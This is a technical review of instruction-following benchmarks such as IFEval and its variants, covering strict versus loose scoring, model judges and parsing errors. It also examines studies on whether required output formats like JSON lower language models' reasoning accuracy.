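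In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that IFEval does not assess the task itself. They defend this design choice by arguing that a response must meet the constraints before it can count as following the whole prompt. That is true, but a response can meet the constraints and still fail the task, so IFEval mostly measures format compliance, not instruction following as a whole. Two later benchmarks, KCIF and MathIF, also score the answer.

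### Four scores from the same responses

According to *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), the 541 prompts contain 834 constraints, or about 1.5 each. Instruction-level accuracy is the percentage of those constraints the model meets. Prompt-level accuracy is the percentage of prompts on which it meets every constraint.

Prompt-level accuracy falls quickly as constraints accumulate. If a model meets each of three constraints 90% of the time, and the results are independent, it meets all three only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A model that scores 73% at the prompt level may therefore meet each individual constraint much more often than that.

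Either accuracy can be strict or loose. Strict scoring applies the program to the response as written. If a prompt requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence about the cake in bold, the asterisks that produce the bold type break the match, and the response fails. For loose scoring, Zhou and colleagues remove such asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, which gives eight versions including the original. The constraint counts as met if any version passes. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a response with "Sure, here is the answer:" before correct JSON, a standard data format, which fails under strict scoring but passes under loose scoring.

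Loose scoring also passes some responses that violate the constraints. If the limit is 100 words and a response has 110, removing a 15-word opening line brings it under the limit. And because loose scoring checks each constraint separately, two constraints can pass on different versions of the same response. For example, a prompt might require at least 100 words and nothing but JSON. A 105-word response with a seven-word introduction meets the length requirement. Removing the introduction meets the JSON requirement but leaves only 98 words, so neither version meets both.

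In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.89% on whole prompts and 83.57% on single constraints under strict scoring. Under loose scoring, it scored 79.30% and 85.37%. Counting single constraints instead of whole prompts raised the score by six to seven points, and loose scoring raised it by about two. Dong and colleagues follow several model developers in using the strict prompt-level score, but a score labelled only "IFEval" could be any of the four.

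### The skills inside the constraints

A model can fail a check because the constraint is hard to meet, rather than because it disregarded the instruction. To write exactly 12 sentences, it has to plan a text of that length and keep count while writing, and it cannot revise what it has already written. Constraints on letters are difficult because the model handles text as tokens, so its input does not directly show how a word is spelled.

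Harada and colleagues gave GPT-4o one constraint at a time. When instructed to, it always added a title, wrapped the response in quotation marks or avoided commas, but it produced the right number of sentences only 73% of the time. The difficulty of counting explains this gap much better than a weaker tendency to obey instructions about sentences.

The table below sorts common IFEval constraints by the main skill each one requires. The scores come from Dong and colleagues, who tested several versions of every prompt. The first column of scores gives the average across six models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-32B.

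| Main skill | Example of a constraint | Six models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding fixed text or markers | a title in double angular brackets | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Keeping something out of the whole response | no commas | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| Copying exactly | repeat the request before answering | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Writing valid code or data | all output in JSON | 92.5% | 88.8% |
| Planning and tracking length | a number of words | 89.7% | 96.0% |
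| Planning and tracking length | a number of sentences | 86.2% | 97.7% |
| Planning where a word will go | a set first word for a given paragraph | 82.5% | 96.7% |
| Controlling letter case | capital letters only | 79.7% | 80.4% |
| Tracking letters | a letter appearing a set number of times | 74.2% | 97.0% |

Difficulty with counting explains many of the weaker models' failures, but few of GPT-5's. GPT-5 scored 97.0% on counting letters, the hardest type for the models as a group, but only 80.4% on writing in capitals. Dong and colleagues suggest that models may not be well trained to recognise which tokens contain lowercase letters, but this does not fit well with GPT-5's success at counting letters. The checker could be partly at fault, since this constraint requires English as well as capitals, and language-detection software may make more mistakes on text in capitals. Running the checker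 on passages that people have confirmed to be correct would show whether it is.

Failures also differ in size. If a prompt allows 600 words, responses of 605 and 1,500 words both score zero, although only the first looks like an attempt to stay within the limit. A model's chain of thought can help show whether it tried to follow an instruction. Harada and colleagues print one from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, responding to a prompt for a blog post about sleep that sets five constraints. The model lists all five and collects words containing "m", because the letter has to appear at least six times. If a response fails after planning like this, the model probably didn't overlook the instruction.

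The opposite mistake is to credit a model with obeying a constraint that its response would have met anyway. The blog post also has to be at least 400 words long, and 400 words of ordinary English contain roughly forty "m"s, so a model that never received the instruction about the letter would almost certainly pass. The 487-word limit on the ice rink question is similar. The IFEval score does not subtract passes that would have happened without the instruction. A simple control would be to delete each constraint from its prompt, run the model again and count how often it still passes.

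### Small changes to the prompt

A model that can meet a constraint should do so however the user phrases the request. Dong and colleagues first tested this with word limits. They took 48 IFEval prompts and varied the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten, wording it as "at least", "at most" and "around". Qwen3-8B's results were unstable. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures, even though the new limit is easier to meet.

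Dong and colleagues then built IFEval++, which has ten versions of each of the 541 prompts: the original and nine variations. Three variations reword the prompt, three add a compatible extra constraint that the scorer does not check, and three either change a setting, such as the number of words, or keep the constraint and change the task. A model gets credit for a prompt only if it passes all ten versions, a measure they call reliable@10.

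GPT-5 had the smallest relative drop of the 46 models, 18.3%, from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on all ten versions. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had the largest, 61.8%, from 58.0% to 22.2%. The order of the models also changed, with Gemma-3-27B rising from 17th among the open models on IFEval to 7th on IFEval++.

Part of the drop occurs because passing ten tests is harder than passing one. If the results were independent, GPT-5, with a 95.9% chance on each version, would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Its actual score was higher, so its failures must have clustered on certain prompts. To isolate the effect of repetition, Dong and colleagues also gave some models the original prompt ten times. Llama 3.3 70B met the constraints for 92.1% of the prompts in a single attempt, 85.6% in all ten attempts at the original prompt, and 71.0% in all ten different versions. Changing the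 prompt therefore lowered the score more than repeating it did. The comparison is not exact, because the repeated attempts used random sampling and the different versions did not.

The variations also differ in difficulty. The sleep prompt changes from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", and Dong and colleagues found "around" the hardest form. Changing only the wording is a purer test of reliability, and GPT-5 did better on it, passing the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases.

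Another experiment shows that a model that follows instructions inconsistently may still have the necessary skills. Dong and colleagues let models write several responses to each prompt and used a program to check whether any passed. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B passed all ten versions more often than Llama 3.3 70B did with one. In ordinary use there may be no program to pick out the passing response, so the single-attempt score is still the better guide to what a user will get.

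### More constraints at once

IFEval prompts have at most three constraints, and prompts with different numbers of constraints also have different tasks, so a lower score on prompts with three constraints could come from harder tasks. Harada and colleagues avoided this problem in ManyIFEval by taking 216 tasks from IFEval and writing ten prompts for each, with one to ten constraints. They kept 15 of the 25 constraint types, leaving out those that conflict easily or that models rarely satisfy, and made sure that every combination could be satisfied.

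| Model | All met, 1 constraint | All met, 5 constraints | All met, 10 constraints | Share of single constraints met, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 90% | 78% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 72% | 48% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 57% | 21% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 63% | 19% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 40% | 2% | 75% |

Models with similar IFEval scores can differ widely in how often they meet many constraints at once. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B scored 86.1, 84.3 and 84.1 on IFEval, but with ten constraints, GPT-4o met all of them about ten times as often as Qwen2.5-72B. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are no guide to current performance.

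ManyIFEval can also test the independence assumption behind the 73% calculation. GPT-4o met constraints 94% of the time when they appeared alone. At that rate, it would meet all ten constraints in a prompt 54% of the time, but it managed 21%. When ten constraints appeared together, its success rate on each fell to 85%, which predicts 20% for all ten (0.85^10). Harada and colleagues found the same pattern across six models. Multiplying the rates for constraints given alone missed the true score by an average of 34 percentage points, and multiplying the rates for constraints given together missed it by 2. Independence is therefore a good approximation for predicting the joint score, provided that the rates come from prompts with the same number of constraints, because each constraint is harder to meet when others are present.

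One reason may be that some constraints make others harder to follow, even when all of them can be met at once. In a similar test with Python code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept every line within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. One of the five required the notice of the MIT License, a standard software licence. In its usual layout, the notice has a line of 78 characters, which becomes 80 when a comment sign and a space are added. Harada and colleagues do not test this explanation, but if it is right, the low score reflects the conflict between these two rules more than a general limit on how many rules the model can handle.

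*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) avoids such interactions by using only one kind of instruction. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the figure fell to 18 or 19. This test measures load much more cleanly than ManyIFEval, although users would not normally want words replaced in a meaningless text.

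A model can score very low on a long list of rules even if it follows each rule most of the time. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Eliav in which five models received between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost every response broke at least one. A model that follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, will follow all of them in only 1.7% of its responses. Readers need the score for single rules to distinguish that model from one that ignores half the list.

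### Instructions that go against training

Most IFEval constraints fit the habits that models acquire in training. Responses with titles, bullet points and sections are common in training data, so a model may comply partly because it would write that way anyway. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses instructions that conflict with those habits. Its eight types of instruction reverse conventions that human writers follow when they prepare training responses, such as correct spelling.

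The benchmark has 1,012 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. One prompt asks why people stop at red lights and requires three sentences with one, two and three typing errors respectively. Others require code without comments, ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs, or answers to ten easy questions with exactly five correct. Some change the instructions partway through or require answers that contradict known facts. The prompts are deliberately odd, and the paper compares them to the puzzles in an IQ test, which people do not meet in daily life either.

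Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a large open model without a thinking mode, ranked 5th of 15 models on IFEval but last on Inverse IFEval. OpenAI's o3 ranked near the top on both. A high IFEval score therefore does not guarantee that a model will follow an instruction of a kind that was rare in its training.

The scores for the separate types don't fully fit the idea that Qwen was simply unable to override its training. On the English prompts, it scored 85.4% for leaving comments out of code, slightly above o3's 82.9%. But it scored only 21.7% for avoiding the usual formatting and 21.9% for giving the required number of wrong answers, while o3 scored 68.4% and 78.9%. If overriding training were a single ability, these scores should be closer together.

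Some of the types also test much more than obedience. In one prompt, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to choose their total for 20 days from 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. The correct total is 1,520, and a good response must point out that no option is right. The prompt does not tell the model to look for errors, so failing to do so does not break an instruction. The thinking version of the same Qwen model scored 5.9% on this type, compared with 34.8% for the version without thinking, even though its overall English score was 14 points higher. An average over eight such different demands is hard to interpret. Qwen's fall in the ranking shows mainly that IFEval covers a narrow range of instructions.

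### When a model is the judge

A simple program cannot easily check whether a response has exactly three typing errors or points out that a question is flawed, so *Inverse IFEval* uses language models as judges, as do many benchmarks with a wider range of constraints.

FollowBench tests constraints on content, situation, style, format and the imitation of examples. It starts with a simple instruction and adds one constraint at each level, up to five. Kutomanov reports that almost all of the 13 models in the original study did worse at level five than at level one. Harada and colleagues point out that models sometimes score better at a higher level than at a lower one when the prompts mix types of constraint. They add that this part of the benchmark has only 17 prompts per level, so one response changes the score by almost six percentage points.

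AgentIF is closer to real use, with 707 instructions drawn from 50 real applications in which a model acts as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks. A typical prompt combines the application's long set of standing instructions with a user's request. The constraints cover form, content, style and the correct use of tools, and some apply only under certain conditions. Even the best model in the 2025 study fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions, and according to Kutomanov, models had most trouble with complicated constraint structures and tool descriptions. This result is compatible with IFEval scores above 90% because AgentIF's prompts are longer, its constraints are more varied, and a model that misses one of many constraints fails the whole instruction.

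Unlike code, a model judge can assess meaning, such as whether a letter sounds angry or whether a condition applied in a particular case. It can also give "bananas" no credit as an answer about ice rinks. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses FollowBench for this reason, to test a training method on instructions that code cannot check.

A model used as a judge is less accurate than a program on constraints that a program can check well. Harada and colleagues graded the same ManyIFEval responses with a program and with GPT-4o. With five constraints, the program passed 57.4% of the responses and GPT-4o passed 81.5%. With ten, the figures were 21.3% and 65.7%. The pass rate fell by 36.1 points under the program but only 15.8 under GPT-4o, so using GPT-4o as the judge hid most of the decline that the benchmark was built to measure. The program's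 figures match those for GPT-4o's own responses, so the model was apparently grading its own work, and a model that miscounts while writing may also miscount while checking.

Inverse IFEval raised its judging's agreement with human experts from 88% to 98% by choosing the best judge for each type of instruction, adjusting the layout of the grading prompt and adding clearer criteria. Judging errors push scores towards the middle. If a judge is right 88% of the time on good and bad responses alike, a model that deserves 90% will score about 80%, and one that deserves 30% will score about 35%. At 98% accuracy, they will score about 88% and 31%. Even at that accuracy, the one-point gap between o3 and o3-mini at the top of the English ranking is too small to mean much.

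A model judge also makes results harder to compare over time. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* used GPT-4o-mini to grade FollowBench. If another team uses a stronger model, the same responses could receive different scores. A program always gives the same response the same score, and although it can be wrong, anyone can read the code and find the mistake.

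Dong and colleagues found several mistakes of this kind in IFEval. One prompt required the symbol "#" at least four times, but the checker accepted only letters. Another required the letter "o" at least six times, but the checker was set to accept fewer than six. A third required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas without using commas. A model that follows such prompts exactly will lose marks on the uncorrected benchmark. It makes sense to use programs for counting and exact matching and judges for meaning, with people checking a sample of the judges' decisions.

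### Whether IFEval still separates the leading models

By 2025, the best models scored close to the maximum on IFEval. GPT-5 scored 95.9% in tests by Dong and colleagues, and the five best proprietary models all scored between 93.3% and 95.9%. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a model whose true success rate is 95% will usually score between about 93% and 97%, and chance alone could produce most of these differences. The leading models of late 2026 are generally stronger, so IFEval is unlikely to rank them reliably. A low score can still reveal a problem, especially in a small model or one just trained in a new way.

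Harder versions of IFEval leave more room for scores to differ. On IFEval++, the same five proprietary models ranged from about 71% to 78%, three times the spread on IFEval. IFBench instead changes the constraints themselves, using 58 types that do not appear in IFEval.

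## How a required answer format changes reasoning scores

Reasoning benchmarks usually require a specific answer format only so that a program can find the answer, whereas IFEval and IFBench require one to test whether the model uses it. A required format can lower a reasoning score, either because the scorer misses correct answers written in an unexpected form or because having to use the format makes the model solve fewer problems.

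Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems when it can answer in any form and 74 when it must answer in JSON, but the scorer recognises only 65 of those 74 correct answers. The reported score is 65, a drop of 15 points. A better scorer would restore only nine of those points, which are correct answers that the current one missed. The other six come from wrong answers. They are a format tax, meaning accuracy that a model loses when it must answer in a prescribed format.

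### How a pattern misses a correct answer

Scorers typically find a model's answer with a regular expression, a pattern that a program searches for in the text. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured how often this method fails for 36 open models on 15 benchmarks. They prompted each model to end with the words "Final answer:" and its answer, and the pattern captured whatever followed those words. The scorer then compared the captured text with the answer key, and on multiple-choice questions the two had to be identical.

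One problem asks for the square of the length of an angle bisector in a triangle with sides of 6, 8 and 10. Falcon-3 7B found the correct value, 45, and ended with the required words, but it put the number inside typesetting commands that draw a box, a format the original MATH scorer requires. The pattern captured the commands along with the number, so the response didn't match "45" and scored zero, which is a matching error. If the model had ended with "So the value is 45", the pattern would have captured nothing, which is a parsing failure.

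To measure how much these errors lowered scores, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used a strong language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, to judge every response against the answer key. The table shows how far the pattern-based score fell below the judge's score on MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Responses with no answer found | Points lost to parsing failures | Points lost to matching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
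| Llama-3 3B | 47.4% | 14.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 16.1% | 2.0 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3 70B | 6.0% | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.3% | 1.3 | 36.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.3% | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The scorer found no answer in almost half of Llama-3 3B's responses, but this lowered the model's score by only 14 points because about 70% of those responses were wrong anyway. Some probably never reached an answer, since the experiment cut every response off at 2,048 tokens. Qwen-3 32B nearly always wrote the required words, and the scorer found no answer in only 4.3% of its responses. But the text after those words often didn't match the answer letter exactly, perhaps because the model added the text of the option. Its score fell by almost 38 points, and it dropped 19 places in the ranking of 36 models. A developer who checked only how often the scorer found an answer would have missed this problem.

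Larger models are also affected. On MATH, the scorer found no answer in 92.1% of Llama-3 70B's responses, which lowered its score by 71.5 points. The token limit cannot explain much of this loss, because the judge accepted more than three-quarters of those responses. It would rarely accept a response that stopped before the answer, so the model must have finished its solutions but stated the answers in a form the scorer did not recognize. Llama-3 8B lost about 20 points in total on the same test, so comparing the two models by pattern matching would mostly measure how they end a solution.

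Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, scored GSM8K responses with a pattern that required "The final answer is" followed directly by digits, so a dollar sign before the number would break the match. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 43.7% with this pattern and 75.5% when another model, Claude 3 Haiku, extracted the answers instead. Llama-3 8B scored 46.9% and 55.7%, which placed it three points ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo with the pattern and 20 points behind with model extraction. Gemma 2 9B led Claude 3 Haiku by 15 points with the pattern and by 0.2 points with model extraction.

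### Whether a model judge removes the problem

Checking an answer against a key is much easier than judging whether a letter sounds angry, and a good judge makes few mistakes. In the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, eleven people labelled 3,212 of the responses and agreed with the judge, Nemotron, 97.5% of the time. Of the 80 disagreements, a third involved responses ambiguous enough to support either verdict, 19% occurred because a person misread something, and 17% because Nemotron did. Pattern matching did much worse, agreeing with Nemotron's labels on 88.8% of multiple-choice responses, 87.3% of mathematics responses and 73.0% of responses that had to quote a passage.

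However, some judge models are less accurate than a pattern. On GSM8K, the pattern agreed with the labels 94.4% of the time. As a judge, Qwen-3 14B agreed 99.0% of the time, but Qwen-3 0.6B agreed only 71.2% of the time, and JudgeLM 33B, a model built for evaluation, only 44.3%. The Qwen and Gemma judges were no more accurate when they wrote out their reasoning first.

Large judges are also expensive to run, so Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small classifier on about a million of Nemotron's labels. On MATH it agreed with those labels 93.7% of the time, while the labels agreed with people 98.6% of the time. The classifier agrees with a person when both match the label or both differ from it. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, its agreement with people is

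0.937 × 0.986 + 0.063 × 0.014 = 0.925

or 92.5%. A classifier trained on a judge's labels may learn the judge's mistakes, which would break the independence assumption. But even if it copied every one of them, the figure would only fall to 92.3%.

Calling the classifier only when the pattern finds nothing reduces the number of classifier calls, but it raised agreement on multiple-choice responses only from 88.8% to 90.5%, compared with 97.7% when the classifier read every response. It doesn't help with models like Qwen-3 32B, because the pattern captures their answers but fails to match them, so the classifier isn't called.

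Scoring errors distort comparisons between models or formats mainly when they affect some more than others. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) scored responses to MATH problems with both a program and a model judge. The program rejected answers that the judge accepted in 3.3% of free-form responses, 4.4% of JSON responses and 10.5% of responses in Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. For example, it rejected "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" because the answer key had "3,5,7". Because these errors were more common in formatted responses, they made formatted reasoning look worse than it was. Switching to the judge cut the average loss from formatting on these problems from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss came from the program's scoring.

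Judges have trouble with responses that contain several possible answers. Long responses with more than one valid sub-answer caused 22% of the disagreements between Nemotron and the human labellers. Programs can also misgrade responses that contain several answers. In one case that Lee and colleagues reviewed, the program accepted a response that mentioned the correct answer, −2, before giving 1 as its final answer, while the judge rejected it.

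Tam and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku to score their experiments, but the model they checked against human readings was GPT-4-Turbo, which was right on 293 of 300 responses. Claude 3 Haiku's agreement with GPT-4-Turbo was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is close enough to trust a gain of 32 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but not a difference of one or two.

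### The 2024 claim that strict formats harm reasoning

A required format may make a model reason worse, even with a perfect scorer. Tam and colleagues tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, with nine versions of each prompt. They concluded that format restrictions reduce reasoning ability and that stricter ones generally reduce it more. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 76.0% in ordinary text, 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON of any kind, and 49.3% when the prompt also gave a schema (the list of fields the JSON must contain). Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about 89% in all three conditions.

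Some of the largest drops have simpler explanations than a conflict between JSON and reasoning. On a task that required joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 56.7% in ordinary text and 1.8% in JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON. All of its JSON-mode responses put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model generated its answers without the benefit of a chain of thought.

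A plain-text format can lower scores in the same way. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested 36 models on GSM8K problems with three instructions. With no format requirement, the models averaged 73.6%. They averaged the same when they could reason freely but had to end with "Final answer:" and the number. When they had to respond with only that line, they averaged 43.1%. The last two conditions required the same line, so the 30-point drop comes from the ban on writing out reasoning, and the format itself did not lower the average.

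Parsing failures explain another large drop. Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% on GSM8K in ordinary text and 23.4% with a JSON schema, but Tam and colleagues could not parse 60% of its JSON responses on that task. If it had matched its ordinary-text accuracy on the other 40%, it would have scored about 35%, so parsing failures alone could account for about 52 of the 63 lost points. The paper's argument that parsing errors are not the main cause of the losses holds for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose JSON failed to parse 0.13% of the time, but not for Claude 3 Haiku.

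Strict formats sometimes raised scores. In a medical task with 49 possible diagnoses, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.6% in ordinary text, 60.3% when the prompt required JSON and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format narrowed the possible answers, which made it easier to select a valid one. Their 2024 study is good evidence that a format can change a score, but weaker evidence that writing in JSON makes a model reason badly.

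### The prompt and the decoder

Developers can obtain a format by asking for it in the prompt or by enforcing it with constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the format. The software sets the probability of each invalid token to zero and rescales the rest:

new probability = original probability / total original probability of all valid tokens

Constrained decoding removes any next token that the format forbids and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a model gives a line break a probability of 0.6, a comma 0.3 and a closing bracket 0.1. If the format forbids a line break at that point, the comma rises to 0.75 and the bracket to 0.25. Because the software checks only the next token, it can lead the model to write a response that would otherwise have been very unlikely. Many researchers therefore blamed constrained decoding for the lost accuracy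 and tried to improve the method.

Lee and colleagues tested this explanation with ten models and four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The tasks were 500 MATH problems, GPQA Diamond, the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, and a set of writing assignments. On the reasoning tasks, they gave credit for a correct answer even if the response broke the format. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the three reasoning tasks when the models did not use a thinking mode.

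| Model | Free-form accuracy | Prompt requires a format | Constrained decoding as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
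| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models are open and the last four are closed. Lee and colleagues separated the two causes in the open models by keeping the prompt fixed and switching constrained decoding on and off. The prompt lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered them by a further 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it with the prompt alone. Better decoding software could therefore recover only a small part of the loss.

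GPT-5.4 nano is an exception. With constrained decoding in XML, its accuracy on the MATH problems fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and constraint. Lee and colleagues think that OpenAI trained the newer model on constrained JSON and that the skill did not carry over to other formats.

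Constrained decoding also provides a version of the intervention test. In the open models, it raised the share of responses in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 57.3% to 55.7%. The result shows that valid formatting does not by itself improve reasoning. But because the software enforced the format, the result is little evidence of what would happen if training made the model itself better at following formats.

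It is less clear how a format request lowers accuracy, but it may lead a model to write less of its working. Formatted responses were shorter than free-form ones 71% of the time, by a median of 162 tokens across all pairs, and answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length changed most. When the prompt required a format, 24% of the answers that were right in free form became wrong. Overall accuracy fell only from 61.5% to 57.3%, so about 15 answers in every 100 changed from right to wrong and about 11 from wrong to right. The models also generated text with random sampling, so many answers would have changed if they had attempted the same prompt again.

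### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If the loss comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, separating them should help. Lee and colleagues tested this in two ways with the open models. First, they had the model answer freely, then convert its answer to the required format in a second request. Compared with a single formatted response, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and worsened it in two, and the average gain was 6.8 points. Second, they had the model use its thinking mode before writing the formatted response. This improved accuracy in 43 combinations, with an average gain of 9.2 points, but worsened it in 11.

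Not all of this gain is recovered format tax. After the second request, Olmo 3.1 32B scored about eight points higher on GPQA than it had in free form. To exceed its free-form score, the model must have corrected some answers while reformatting them, or restated answers that the scorer had failed to find the first time. Thinking also gives a model more computation with or without a required format, so the fairest comparison is between formatted and free-form responses that both use thinking. On the MATH problems, the gap between these was zero to three points for most of the open models.

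Requiring models to write in LaTeX lowered the quality scores that a GPT-5.2 judge gave to their writing assignments, by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B. The scores stayed low when Lee and colleagues had the judge read only the prose, with the LaTeX commands removed, so the judge was not simply marking down the commands. Using the thinking mode did not help and sometimes made the loss larger.

Three of the four closed models lost nothing on average when the prompt required a format, so a format tax is not inevitable. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the clearest example, with accuracy changes between −0.3 and +3.3 points in all 12 combinations of task and format. A poor free-form baseline can hide a format tax, though. GPT-5.4 nano lost about 1.5 points on the MATH problems and 1.4 on GPQA, but its average also includes a gain of ten points on ZebraLogic, where the reasoning field seems to have made it work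 through the clues more carefully. Olmo 3.1 32B also did better on ZebraLogic with a format, partly because 16% of its free-form responses were guesses with no reasoning.

### Whether the cause is the format or the model's limits

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that a format does harm only when a model has little capacity to spare. On GSM8K, which was easy for all four tested models, JSON changed accuracy by at most four points. The results were very different on the hardest level of MATH, where Fan compared a short request to think step by step with a long JSON schema that had fields for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. Fan also used a third prompt to ask for the same content in ordinary prose, because a long prompt might be distracting in itself.

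| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The detailed instructions lowered Haiku's score by 8 points, and putting the same content in JSON lowered it by another 28. Lee and colleagues found no format tax for the same model, but they allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens. Fan allowed only 2,048, and 49% of Haiku's JSON responses hit that limit. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, Haiku's JSON score rose to 84.0%. A shorter schema with a single field for reasoning removed the loss completely. The two studies therefore agree about Haiku, whose score drops little or not at all with a simple format and enough room, but drops a great deal with a long schema and a tight limit.

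The token limit does not explain GPT-4o-mini's loss. None of its responses reached the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its JSON score only from 34% to 36%. The length of the schema mattered much more. The model scored 58.3% with the short schema and 36.3% with the long one, compared with 59.0% without JSON in the same set of runs. This difference between the schemas is the best evidence in either study that a complicated format can interfere with reasoning even when the model has plenty of tokens available. In another set of runs, the model scored 56.7% when it reasoned freely first and then converted its solution to JSON, though the prompt for this was much shorter than the long schema.

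The broader theory of spare capacity is harder to test. Sonnet and Haiku solve almost the same share of the problems when they answer freely, so a difference in accuracy cannot explain why Sonnet loses less when a format is required. Fan points out that on problems both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. That explains why Haiku ran out of tokens, but it doesn't show a general shortage of capacity. A statistical analysis of all four models on four harder benchmarks did find larger losses where a model was weaker on the other benchmarks, but it covered only 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

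The evidence that answer format doesn't affect strong models is also inconsistent. When Fan later reran Sonnet with the long schema, it scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original run, while its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the fall to a change in Anthropic's servers and keeps the original figure. That may be right, but a real format effect would produce the same pattern, so the apparent lack of effect of long schemas on Sonnet needs independent replication.

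Fan reports that Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the study though no longer a leading one, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Ten of the 133 problems went from right to wrong, and three went from wrong to right. A split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time by chance. Pooling these results with GPQA makes the fall statistically significant, but Fan chose that analysis after seeing the data. The result also fits the theory badly, since a model that solves 96% of the problems is well inside the range where structured output should be safe under Fan's rule.

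A more sceptical view is that earlier studies mistook the effects of other differences for effects of format. The field order and failed parsing in the 2024 study show how this can happen. Fan reports that Yuan and colleagues (2026) used causal inference and found no causal effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. But this count doesn't show how large the effect was in the other five, or how small an effect the analysis could have detected. Fan suggests that the tasks may not have been hard enough for the models. The count is also compatible with the large losses from long schemas and from formats that leave no room for working, because those losses arise only in particular conditions.

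### Which comparisons need a format-free control

Comparing reasoning scores is reasonably safe when models can work freely and only have to state the final answer in a set format. On GSM8K, for example, the average score was 73.6% both with and without the closing line, although individual models may depart from the average. The scorer can still fail to recognise answers, even in a multiple-choice format, where Qwen-3 32B lost 36 points to matching errors. A good judge would catch most of these errors by rereading a sample of the responses that the program marked wrong.

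When the whole response has to be in a format such as JSON, a small gap between two models' scores may come from the format. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, requiring a format in the prompt lowered open models' scores by an average of 0.9 to 6.6 points, depending on the model. The requirement could therefore shift the gap between two such models by almost six points, and by more on a single task. That wouldn't erase a 20-point lead, but a four-point lead needs a control test without the required format. Any comparison between an open model and a closed one whose score doesn't drop when a format is required needs the same control.

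A control is also needed when the format puts the answer first, leaves no room for intermediate steps, or combines a long schema with a low token limit. These conditions can lower even a capable model's score by tens of points. Fan found that GPT-4o scored 56.3% on hard MATH problems with free reasoning and 17.0% when the JSON had only an answer field.

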